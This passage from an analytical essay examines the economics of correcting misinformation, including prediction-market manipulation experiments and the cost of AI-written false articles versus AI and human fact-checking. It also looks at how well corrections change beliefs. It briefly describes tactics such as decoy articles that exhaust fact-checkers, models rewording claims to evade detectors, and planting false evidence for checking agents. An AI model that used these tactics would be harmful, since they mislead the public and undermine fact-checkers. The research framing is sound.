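The effect on subscriptions is commercially more valuable than the effect on visits. After five months, about 4.1% of readers who took the geography quiz had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of those who took the AI quiz. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But with about 3,000 tracked readers in each group, the difference is only about 37 people, and the margin of error puts it anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The effect on visits faded within a couple of weeks and came from people who already read the newspaper a lot, with practically no change among light readers.

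Other studies give mixed evidence about what readers reward. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), 40 readers looked at news stories with different labels about AI use, and trust emerged in interviews as the main influence on whether they would subscribe. The German readers kept subscribing although their trust had fallen, which makes sense if they compared the newspaper with alternatives they trusted even less.

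*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a real news photo or an AI-generated image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and many people couldn't remember afterwards where the picture came from. So readers may value a trustworthy source in general without noticing or rewarding the care that went into a particular story.

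*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) is a later, larger trial by the same team as the German experiment. It gave a third of about 150,000 subscribers access to an article that teaches readers to recognize fake videos. This is closer to what a newspaper would do in practice, and with 50,000 people in each group, the trial should estimate the effect on subscriptions much more precisely.

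### Subscribers and strangers

The quiz reminded readers that fakes are hard to spot but didn't correct any false claim, and the readers stayed with a newspaper they already trusted. This is good evidence that noise can raise the value of a trusted source, just as it raises trading profit in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. It is much weaker evidence that a newspaper would profit from correcting the beliefs of people who don't read it.

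Williams points out that subscriptions turn information from a public good into a club good, which only paying members can use. If the *Süddeutsche* investigates the rumour about the blood-pressure drug and puts its article behind a paywall, subscribers get reliable advice and a reason to keep paying, but most of the people who are about to stop taking the drug never see the article. Letting everyone read it would cost almost nothing extra, but if the newspaper gave away all its best work, people would have less reason to subscribe. The reward from subscribers is also fairly small, since the estimated €456,000 a year comes to about €1.60 for each of the newspaper's 285,000 online subscribers.

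Some readers will pay for strangers to be well informed. More than a million people regularly support *The Guardian* even though its website has no paywall. Their money funds corrections that anyone can read, but people who believe a rumour still have to come across those corrections and trust the newspaper.

Organisations that pay for other people's errors have a more direct reason to fund corrections. If 2,000 people stop taking their blood-pressure drug and 20 of them have strokes that cost $30,000 each to treat, a health insurer that covers half the town can expect to lose $300,000. It could pay the pharmacist for many weekends and still save money. The insurer also has a reason to get the facts right, because it would have to pay to treat the cancers if the rumour were true. The drug's manufacturer, by contrast, would gain from denying the rumour whether or not it was true.

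## Prediction markets, where being right is paid

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price works as a forecast, because anyone who thinks a 40-cent contract has a 70% chance of paying can expect to make 30 cents by buying it.

The pharmacist who knew that a rumour about a blood-pressure drug was false had no way to bet against it. Suppose people could trade a contract that pays a dollar if the regulator withdraws the drug within a year, and the rumour pushed its price from 2 cents to 30. He could bet against withdrawal for 70 cents and would almost certainly collect a dollar a year later. His bet would also lower the price that everyone else sees. Such a market comes close to satisfying premise 4, that being right earns correctors more than correcting costs them, and the fixed date makes it easier for them to hold out until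 the truth is known. If informed people can't correct errors here, they are unlikely to correct them in ordinary debate.

### What noise is worth to an informed trader

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an informed trader can earn from other people's noise. In the simplest version of the model, people trade once and the asset then pays its value $v$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $s_v$. One informed trader already knows $v$ and orders $x$ units. Noise traders order $u$ units for reasons unrelated to the value, and $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s_u$. A market maker takes the other side of every order but sees only the total, $x + u$. Competition with other market makers forces him to set the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

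A large total may mean good news or just a lot of noise, so the market maker raises the price by some amount $\lambda$ for each unit ordered:

$$p = p_0 + \lambda(x + u)$$

The informed trader knows that her own order will raise the price. She expects to earn $x(v - p_0 - \lambda x)$, which is largest when $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$. The market maker knows that she trades this way and works out how much of a typical total reflects information, which gives $\lambda = s_v/2s_u$. Her expected profit is then

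$$\frac{s_u s_v}{2}$$

and the variance that remains once people have seen the price is $s_v^2/2$. So the profit grows in proportion to the noise, while the price removes half of the uncertainty however much noise there is.

For example, let $s_v$ be $10 and $s_u$ be 1,000 units. If the asset is worth $10 more than expected, she buys 1,000 units, which raises the price by $5. Her average profit over all possible values is $5,000. If the noise doubles, she buys 2,000 units. The market maker raises the price only half as much per unit, so it still rises by $5. Her average profit doubles to $10,000. When Kyle allowed trading to continue over time, she spread out her orders, and by the end the price reflected everything she knew.

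More noise can even make prices more accurate if people can buy information. Suppose anyone can learn $v$ for $1,200. If $n$ traders do so, each expects to earn $s_u s_v/(\sqrt{n}\,(n+1))$, and together they remove a share $n/(n+1)$ of the uncertainty. Traders keep buying the information until one more buyer would lose money.

| Noise ($s_u$, in units) | Informed traders | Uncertainty the price removes |
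|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 83% |
| 4,000 | 9 | 90% |

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra noise attracts just enough informed traders to keep accuracy the same. Here, informed traders who don't mind risk bet more as the noise grows, which more than offsets the noise and improves accuracy.

*The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) proved that Kyle's solution is the only one, so the model makes a single prediction, unlike the model of De Long and colleagues. But the proof covers normally distributed values, and a prediction market contract pays either $1 or nothing. For such contracts, other researchers found an equilibrium in which the price response to orders is strongly nonlinear. The figure of exactly one half therefore doesn't apply to prediction markets, although noise still hides informed orders there and makes them profitable.

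### Why noise attracts correctors here

De Long and colleagues found that noise makes informed traders trade less, while Kyle found that it makes them trade more. Two assumptions in Kyle's model account for most of the difference. His informed trader is risk neutral, so she cares only about her expected profit. The asset also pays its value right after trading, so she faces no noise trader risk, the risk of having to sell to a crowd that has become more mistaken. In De Long's basic model, either assumption alone would bring the price back to value.

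Real prediction markets lie between the two. A trader can ignore the crowd by holding a contract until it settles, but that may take a year, and most people dislike risk. Someone who correctly believes that a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying will still lose her whole stake 40% of the time. She can reduce this risk by spreading her money over many unrelated questions.

Kyle's market maker also knows what noise traders do on average. If they buy 500 units more than anyone expects, the price in the example with 1,000 units of noise ends up $2.50 too high. If he expects the extra orders, he allows for them and the price is right on average. Directed noise therefore does the most damage when nobody knows which way it is pushing.

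### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Someone who wants voters to think a candidate is winning might buy that candidate's contracts at a loss. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds such a person to a model like Kyle's. The manipulator wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. They allow for the push they expect, so it has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict works like ordinary noise and raises the profit from being informed, so traders gather more information and prices become more accurate on average.

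Hanson defended this idea in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, after a journalist worried that coal and oil interests would manipulate a market on climate change. Hanson granted that a manipulator's order moves the price once it is placed. But he argued that other traders, expecting to profit from such orders, trade more and collect more information. The argument assumes that informed traders have enough money to take the other side and know roughly how badly the manipulator wants to move the price.

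Laboratory markets give mixed support to the idea that informed traders can correct manipulated prices. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that depended on the market's median price. The other traders compensated, and prices were no less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues then asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from prices alone. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to influence them through the price, but the forecasts did not get worse. But in a 2013 experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter, manipulators made prices useless, and the forecasts of inexperienced observers tended to point the wrong way.

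Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts that manipulators help, but even the favourable experiments found only that they did no harm. The predicted benefit is hard to test in a laboratory, because experimenters usually give a fixed group of traders free information, and nobody else can join when profits rise.

### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved the test to a real platform, Manifold. It had around 10,000 active users, who traded in a play currency they could convert into charitable donations, and its prices were about as accurate as those of more traditional prediction markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points in each market in the first group, placed one that lowered it by 5 points in each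 market in the second, and left the third group alone. The bets contained no information, so other traders had good reason to undo them.

| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the effect clearly lasted two months. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Bets on a race settle almost at once, and regular bettors probably agree more closely about what the odds should be.

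The size of the gap after a week also depended on the market:

| Type of market | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the past 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| More traders than the median market | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| More total trading than the median market | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |

All four differences go in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi explain the results with a model in which traders disagree about the odds, dislike risk and have limited money. After a shock, every trader adjusts a little in the right direction, but none has a reason to push the price all the way back. In simulations, 11 traders undid 40% of a shock and 61 traders undid 82%. Traders who also treated the price as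 evidence undid less of the shock, and those who trusted the price completely undid none of it. This may be why an outside estimate from Metaculus helps.

The reward for correcting these prices was also tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a shock would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2. In a market priced near 50%, someone who reversed the largest of these shocks could expect to earn about ten cents for charity.

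Real money would be a stronger incentive, and Rasooly and Rozzi tested it in a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, so the gap started at 8 points, then fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. The gap shrank faster than in the main experiment, but no faster than in the play-money markets where someone had traded in the past day, so recent activity may matter more than the kind of money. The trial was small, and it ended early because Manifold closed its real-money markets in February 2025.

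The lasting errors did little harm to accuracy. After 60 days, the bet still distorted the typical price by about 2.8 points. If a forecast was right on average before the bet, an error of that size adds only 0.0008 to its expected squared error, whereas answering "50%" to every question gives a squared error of 0.25. But a campaign that wants a headline that its candidate has pulled ahead may need only three points. It could also bet repeatedly, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market.

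### Rich traders and fake accounts

Newer platforms accept much larger bets. In 2024 a French trader on Polymarket bet $45 million that Donald Trump would win the election, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with a very rich and mistaken trader. The other traders received imperfect information about public opinion and differed in expertise and budget. They usually corrected the price quickly, but the distortion lasted longer when they were slow to learn or followed the market price instead of their own information.

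The distortion was proportional to the whale's share of the money in the market times the whale's error. This has the same form as the formula for directed noise in an average of opinions, $m \times b$, except that $m$ is now a share of money instead of voices. Weighting by money is a prediction market's main defence against mass-produced text, because a thousand fake accounts with a dollar each can move the price no further than one person with $1,000. The fake accounts could still post persuasive comments below the market, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest testing whether this kind of "buzz" moves prices too.

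Giving influence to the rich may also be less harmful than it sounds. In Siemroth's model of election markets, people with more money to bet have more reason to inform themselves, so the traders who move the price most also tend to know most. This can make prices accurate even if traders start out with biased opinions. It doesn't protect the price from someone willing to lose money to influence the public. The French trader's bet paid off when Trump won in 2024, but nobody could have told from the price alone whether the bet reflected knowledge or an attempt at manipulation.

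### AI systems as traders

AI systems could also do some of the correcting. Bots that look for wrong prices already do a large part of the trading on Manifold. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can combine separate pieces of information by trading. In each market, three AI agents received private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, then took turns buying and selling.

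In the first 1,772 markets, from January 2026, the median final price gave the right answer a probability of 91%. It was almost 100% in the two easiest types of puzzle, 73% in a harder type and 50% in the hardest, no better than chance. The hardest puzzles require an agent to work out what the others must have inferred from each other's trades. Newer models in April 2026 did better on the three easier types. On the hardest, they were less often confidently wrong, but their prices mostly stayed near 50%. Models have improved since then, so current ones may do better.

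Galanis also varied the starting price. A misleading one mattered only in the hardest puzzles, so errors were most likely to last where the agents couldn't work out the answer. More capable agents earned more, but they earned less when the others were capable too. Kyle's informed trader likewise needs someone less informed to trade with.

The agents could post public messages, but in almost all markets they withheld much of what they knew. Human traders have a similar incentive to stay quiet until they have finished buying. A prediction market can therefore produce an accurate number without giving the public any reason to believe it.

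### When outsiders have nothing to add

Paying people to be right works only if someone has useful information and is willing to trade on it. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Final prices implied that 49.4% of these things would happen, but only 45.0% did. In markets that other users created about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points.

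The error developed within a day of the markets opening, as other users traded, including in markets where the person in question never traded. Chen and colleagues found no such error for outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill. Much of the correction came late and from the person, whose trades made up 38% of the movement toward the right answer, compared with 9% for creators of markets about outside events. Strangers can't look up whether someone has started writing, as they can look up polls before an election. Official secrets and private business plans probably cause a similar problem, except that the people who know are often forbidden to trade.

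### Accurate prices that people ignore

An accurate price corrects public opinion only if people believe it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested this in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021), with groups of eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true, and each trader knew one state that was false, so their combined information was enough to identify the true one. The managers saw only the prices and then voted on a policy. Choosing the policy that matched the true state earned them 400 points, a wrong policy lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. In some rounds, two of the traders could earn 1,000 points by getting the managers to choose a particular wrong policy.

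Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90% of rounds. With them, this fell to 75% when everyone knew they were present and 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were. So manipulators made prices less accurate here, contrary to Hanson and Oprea's theory, although nobody could respond by buying more information.

Managers made worse use of the market when they suspected manipulation, even if there was none. When they knew there were no manipulators, 89% of their votes followed the highest price. When they knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators, this fell to 76% in the rounds without any, although the prices were just as reliable. Their votes in those rounds were worth an average of 237 points, compared with 374 if they had always followed the market. In rounds with manipulators, managers often voted against prices that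 were still right most of the time, so they did worse than if they had ignored the market and kept the status quo.

Fake accounts can weaken a prediction market's influence without placing a bet if they can persuade the public that someone has rigged it. This is a problem for premise 5, that corrections reach the misled and change their minds.

### Which public questions a market could settle

A market can settle a question if people will agree on the answer by a known date, outsiders can find relevant evidence, and enough of them trade. Elections, inflation figures and court rulings meet these conditions fairly well. Scientific claims can meet them too, if someone plans a decisive test. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers bet on whether psychology experiments would give the same result when repeated. The prices correctly predicted the outcome for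 71% of the 41 studies.

Many other claims become tradeable only after someone has turned them into narrower questions:

| Claim in the debate | What people could bet on | What would remain disputed |
|---|---|---|
| A blood-pressure drug causes cancer | Whether the regulator will withdraw it by the end of next year | Whether the regulator is right |
| Immigration is causing a crime wave | Whether police will record more violent crime next year | What caused any change |
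| A new tax will ruin small businesses | How many small businesses will close in the first year | Whether the tax is worth it |

Even then, a false claim can survive a lost bet if its supporters blame the regulator or the police statistics.

Wrong prices on distant events are hard to correct even when the question is clear. Suppose an event ten years away has a 2% chance of happening, but a rumour has pushed the price of a $1 contract on it to 5 cents. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a gain of about 3% over the decade. A savings account would probably pay more, so informed traders will leave the error alone unless the platform pays interest on their stakes.

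A dull question may attract too few noise traders to make correcting its price worthwhile, but a sponsor can pay informed traders instead. The sponsor funds an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after every order. The program loses money to traders who move the price toward the right answer, up to a limit the sponsor knows in advance. A health insurer worried about the blood-pressure rumour could put a few thousand dollars into such a market, and the pharmacist could earn something by correcting the price even if nobody else wanted to bet.

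## What it costs to make a false claim and to check one

Most public claims have no prediction market, so most correctors have to recover their costs in some other way. In January 2013, after watching a political talk show featuring Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law, although he hadn't measured anything.

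Premise 4 can still hold even if the law is true. Repairing a window costs far more than breaking it, but people still repair windows because a window is worth more to them than the repair costs. In the same way, a corrector has to weigh the time and effort a correction takes her against what she gains from it.

### When a correction pays

A corrector has to find out what is true and then get people to see the answer. Correcting pays if

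$$N \times q \times g > k + d.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the correction reaches, $q$ is the chance that it changes any one person's mind, and $g$ is what the corrector gains for each mind changed. The cost of checking the claim is $k$, and the cost of being heard is $d$.

Each person who gives up the blood-pressure drug because of the rumour costs the town's health insurer $150 on average. If a human fact-checker charges $700, letters to 2,000 people cost $4,000, and the letter changes the minds of 5% of them, the insurer spends $4,700 and saves $15,000.

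A local newspaper and the pharmacist gain much less. Suppose each earns $1 in extra loyalty for every mind changed. The newspaper can reach its 2,000 readers for free, but the pharmacist has to pay for the letters.

| Corrector | Gain | Cost of being heard | Result with a $700 check | Result with a 20-cent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurer | $15,000 | $4,000 | +$10,300 | +$11,000 |
| Local newspaper | $100 | $0 | −$600 | +$100 |
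| Pharmacist | $100 | $4,000 | −$4,600 | −$3,900 |

Cheaper checking changes the decision only for the newspaper, which has an audience but earns little from each correction. The pharmacist's main problem is the cost of reaching readers, which machine-generated noise could raise by adding messages that compete for their attention.

People who spread noise also have to pay to be heard, for example by buying accounts.

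### What VEX-Bench measured

Having an AI agent check an article costs about twenty cents. For *VEX-Bench* (September 2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues collected 5,880 false or misleading articles written by seven language models on 60 topics from recent news, such as measles outbreaks and interest rates. Some articles were invented, and others distorted real reports. The researchers then had an AI agent with web search check the articles, and compared the cost of checking with the cost of writing.

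| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

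The overall ratio of 12.4 is close to Brandolini's guess. The ratios for individual models differ mostly because some models write much more cheaply than others, while the cost of checking an article only varies between 15 and 22 cents. If the price of the cheapest model fell by another 90%, its ratio would rise from 169 to 1,690, but a corrector would still pay 21.6 cents to check an article.

The ratio matters more if correctors try to answer every article. An operator could generate about 77,000 articles for $100 with the cheapest model, and checking them all would cost about $17,000. A large platform could easily afford that, but many fact-checking organisations couldn't afford to do it often.

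Web search accounts for about two-thirds of the checking cost. Huang and colleagues assumed a commercial price of 2.5 cents per search, which implies between four and five searches per article. A company with its own search engine would probably pay less. Even if searches were free, the agent's reading and reasoning would cost 6.4 cents, more than four times the cost of writing the average article. The writing cost, however, excludes whatever an operator spends on getting the article read.

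### What a person charges for the same job

A human fact-check costs far more than 20 cents. The British charity Full Fact checked more than 2,750 cases for Meta between January 2019 and spring 2025 (Full Fact, 2025). Its *Funding* page lists about £1.56 million in payments from Meta for this work before 2025. That is about £565 per case, or a little over $700, and the true figure is probably higher because the list seems to leave out a year. The first checks were more expensive, at roughly $1,800 each. Full Fact received about $171,000 for the first six months, in which it published 96 checks (Owen, 2019).

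So AI has made both writing and checking cheaper. Suppose that before language models, a hired writer charged $20 for a false article and a fact-checker charged $700 to check it. Checking then cost 35 times as much as writing, compared with 12.4 times in VEX-Bench. But if a person still has to check an article that a model wrote for 1.45 cents, checking costs about 48,000 times as much as writing. Whether AI helps correctors therefore depends largely on how often a machine's check is good enough.

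The 18 cents in VEX-Bench pays for an attempt, which doesn't always produce a verdict. The agent could only use public information from the web, so it couldn't settle claims that required an expert or confidential data.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested how much accuracy depends on finding the right evidence. An AI system that could search a second time when it was unsure gave the right verdict on 47.6% of 63 general claims and 56.4% of 55 climate claims. When the researchers gave the model the right evidence, its accuracy rose to 87.3% and 70.9%. The samples were small, and today's best agents may well search better. But the result fits the cost figures from VEX-Bench, where most of the money went on finding evidence.

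If a machine's verdicts are often wrong, people have to be paid to review them. Suppose an AI agent checks every claim for 18 cents and passes 1% of them to a person who charges $700. The average cost per claim is then about $7. If the agent passes on 10%, the average is about $70. The AI check is a small part of the cost in both cases, so correctors would save much more by reducing the share of claims that need a person than by finding a cheaper model.

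Noise can also make evidence harder to find. Huang and colleagues assumed that nobody had planted false evidence for their agent to find. A check that costs 18 cents under that assumption might cost more, or fail more often, if someone had. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, survey research on attacks that plant false evidence, and argue that researchers should judge defences by how much risk they remove on a limited budget, not just by accuracy.

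### One check can answer many copies

VEX-Bench compares the cost of one article with the cost of one check, but the same false claim often appears in many posts. According to Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025), the company used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label over 27 million Facebook posts in the European Union in the second half of 2024. That is about 180 posts per article, compared with about 23 on Instagram.

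If one check covers 180 posts, even a $700 check by a person costs about $4 per post. A 21.6-cent check by an AI agent costs 0.12 cents per post, slightly less than writing a post with the cheapest model in VEX-Bench. So if an operator uses that model to write 180 versions of the same claim, and the platform recognises them all, the agent's check costs less than writing the posts.

But the platform might not recognise every version. A simple program can find identical copies, but Wei and colleagues describe research in which models reword a false claim so that detectors no longer recognise it. The table shows how much this could matter for 180 versions written by the cheapest model, assuming each version the platform misses needs a new check.

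| Share of further versions that the platform recognises | Checking cost divided by writing cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 50% | 85 |
| 0% | 169 |

Missing 10% of the versions raises the ratio from below 1 to 18. But the table is probably too pessimistic, because checking a claim a second time should take much less work than checking it the first time. The checker already has the evidence and only has to notice that the claim is the same. AI can help with this. Full Fact worked with Google engineers on tools that group politicians' claims by topic and match them with similar claims in the news and on social media.

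The cost per distinct claim is a better measure than the cost per message, because an operator can produce more messages almost for free, but inventing a new claim that people will believe may be harder.

Meta's figures come from a time when AI rewording was less common. The summary of Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, doesn't give the number of posts per fact-check, so it doesn't show whether copies have become harder to match.

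### False articles that look important

Fact-checkers can't check everything, so they often start with the most harmful claims, according to *Attacks by Content* (2025), which adds that AI agents may have to prioritize similarly because finding evidence takes substantial resources. Fact-checkers at the French news agency AFP left some hoaxes unchecked because they lacked time or couldn't find definitive evidence, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study that found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. Capacity may also be shrinking, since Indicator found that Meta had renewed many of its fact-checking contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, but often for much less money.

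Someone can exploit triage to waste fact-checkers' time. Suppose an organisation can check ten claims a week, enough to cover all ten harmful claims that are spreading. An operator then publishes 40 false articles that look just as important. If the fact-checkers can't tell which claims matter, they will on average check only two of the ten harmful ones. At the average price in VEX-Bench, the 40 articles cost 58 cents.

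An AI check of all 50 articles would cost only about $9, but correct verdicts wouldn't separate the decoys from the claims that are doing harm, because both are false. The main difference is that hardly anyone is reading the decoys.

Huang and colleagues measured how important the articles in VEX-Bench looked. An AI judge scored each one on whether it contained checkable claims, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources seemed, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much work it would take to check. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human annotators. Health articles scored highest for potential harm, and finance articles for apparent credibility.

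Huang and colleagues concluded from these scores that fact-checkers would often give such articles priority. But they didn't observe real triage, and their judge saw only the text, while fact-checkers and platforms can also see how far a claim has spread. In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, Meta said it ranks cases for its moderators by "severity and virality", and that the number of user reports affects neither its response times nor its decisions. An operator therefore can't push a decoy up Meta's queue just by having a thousand fake accounts report it. He would have to make it look popular, which takes more work and gives the platform more chances to notice the accounts.

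Waiting to see what spreads also means that many people will have read a false claim before it qualifies for a check. In the meantime, platforms can take cheaper steps, such as reducing a post's reach. During the same six months, Meta did this to over 7.2 million Facebook posts in Europe that it judged likely to be misinformation, far more than people could have checked one by one. Users appealed about 120,000 of these decisions, and Meta reversed nearly 12,000 of them.

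Some decoys are also easy to spot. The invented articles in VEX-Bench often named real institutions but made up the people they quoted, and only 2% to 6% of the contact details were real, depending on the model. Looking up a press officer's phone number takes one search, which would cost 2.5 cents. This check works less well on distorted versions of real reports, which tend to keep the real sources, and operators could learn to avoid inventing contacts. On X, where volunteers write and rate the corrections, decoys would use up the raters' time rather than money.

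### A model of information pollution

Cheap noise could also change what people choose to produce. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a market in which producers use AI and skilled human labour to make high-quality or low-quality content. A single platform decides how much to promote each kind and how much low-quality content to remove, so as to maximise its advertising profit. Consumers see an unreliable sign of quality and can pay to find out for certain, at a cost that varies from one consumer to another.

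The main assumption is that AI can replace people in low-quality work, but mostly assists them in high-quality work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to another when prices change. Zhang and Zhang assume that it is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content. The cost of producing one unit is then

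$$c = \frac{1}{A}\left[\delta^{\sigma} r^{1-\sigma} + (1-\delta)^{\sigma} w^{1-\sigma}\right]^{1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $r$ is the price of AI, $w$ is the wage, $\delta$ is the weight of AI in production and $A$ is productivity. With the values in their simulation, halving the price of AI makes low-quality content 46% cheaper and high-quality content only 16% cheaper. Zhang and Zhang present this kind of gap as a consequence of the assumption about $\sigma$. It also requires AI to be cheap enough compared with labour, which is probably true today.

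The market then produces too much low-quality content for three reasons. Its producers don't bear the harm it does, and the platform can profit from promoting it. Consumers also check too little, because each person who checks makes the signs of quality more reliable for everyone else but receives nothing for it. The pharmacist likewise receives nothing for the benefit that checking gives others.

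Zhang and Zhang propose a remedy for each cause: a tax on low-quality content, a requirement to show where content came from, and a legal duty for platforms to consider their users' welfare. In theory, the three together produce the best possible outcome, but the simulation gives weaker support for this.

| Policy in the simulation | Social welfare | Share of attention that goes to low-quality content |
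|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 77% |
| A stand-in for the tax | 78.7 | 66% |
| Cheaper checking for consumers | 79.3 | 61% |
| Joint policy | 79.8 | 75% |

The joint policy raises welfare the most, but it hardly reduces pollution. Making claims easier to check achieves about 70% of that gain and reduces pollution much more. Zhang and Zhang take the results as evidence that policies work best in combination. But they chose the simulation's values instead of estimating them from data, and the differences in welfare are only 1% or 2%, so other values might change the ranking.

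According to the paper's abstract, the equilibrium is also unique, but the proof shows only that at least one exists, so there could be several. In one, many people might check and the signs of quality would stay reliable, while in another, few people would check and the signs would be nearly useless. A temporary subsidy for checking might then move the market from the second equilibrium to the first, and the benefit could last after the subsidy ended.

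A tax on low-quality content would have the same cost problem it is supposed to solve, because somebody would first have to identify that content, which for false claims means checking them. Governments could instead tax all AI-generated text, but that would also tax accurate corrections.

The model's biggest omission is that it lets AI reduce the cost of producing claims but not the cost of checking them. The gap between Full Fact's $700 and VEX-Bench's 18 cents suggests that checking has become thousands of times cheaper for claims that a machine can settle. For those claims, the model probably overestimates the damage from cheap AI. It better describes claims that still need an expert, a phone call or a confidential document.

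## How far corrections change beliefs, and for how long

An accurate check, however cheap, does little for public debate if its readers go on believing the false claim. Premise 5 is that corrections reach the misled and change their minds. In the blood-pressure rumour example, the insurer's letter changed the minds of 5% of its readers, but that figure was only an illustration. Researchers can test whether corrections change minds by showing one to a random part of a group and then asking everyone in the group what they believe.

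Studies of corrections usually measure belief accuracy, meaning how closely people's confidence in a claim matches the evidence. If people rate a false claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), accuracy improves as the rating falls. Someone who moves from 80 to 66 has become more accurate but still thinks the claim is probably true. A good correction also leaves belief in true claims unchanged, since a reader who now doubts everything isn't better informed.

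### What one fact-check does

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that tested 22 fact-checks, two of them in all four countries. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing a false claim without a correction raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

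During the pandemic, political scientists ran similar tests in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Their fact-checks rejected four claims, including that antibiotics cure COVID-19 and that China had created the virus as a bioweapon. Belief in the four claims fell by 30% in the American sample, 45% in the British sample, and 19% and 16% in two Canadian samples. It often fell most among the people who had been most misinformed, and belief in true claims hardly changed. But the fact-checks also made people less likely to believe that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, although none of them had addressed that claim. Experts later took it more seriously than they had when the study began.

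Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find smaller effects. In 2020, Nathan Walter and colleagues combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with about 21,000 participants in total, and found an average improvement in accuracy of 0.29 standard deviations. That means a typical person who has read a fact-check is more accurate than about 61% of those who haven't. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 205 results on scientific misinformation. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, too uncertain to tell apart from zero. Corrections worked better when they were detailed or when the issue wasn't politically polarized.

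### Claims that linger and corrections that backfire

A false claim can keep influencing people after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment from the 1990s, people read about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when asked to explain the smoke. They did so less often if the story offered another cause, such as arson. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) draws the same lesson from later research, that a correction works better if it offers another explanation in place of the false one. So the pharmacist should say what does cause the cancers people are worried about, if he knows.

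Corrections would do harm if they had a backfire effect, making people believe the false claim more strongly. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to say that it had them. Thomas Wood, Porter's co-author, recalls in IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study* that researchers then widely believed corrections were making the problem worse.

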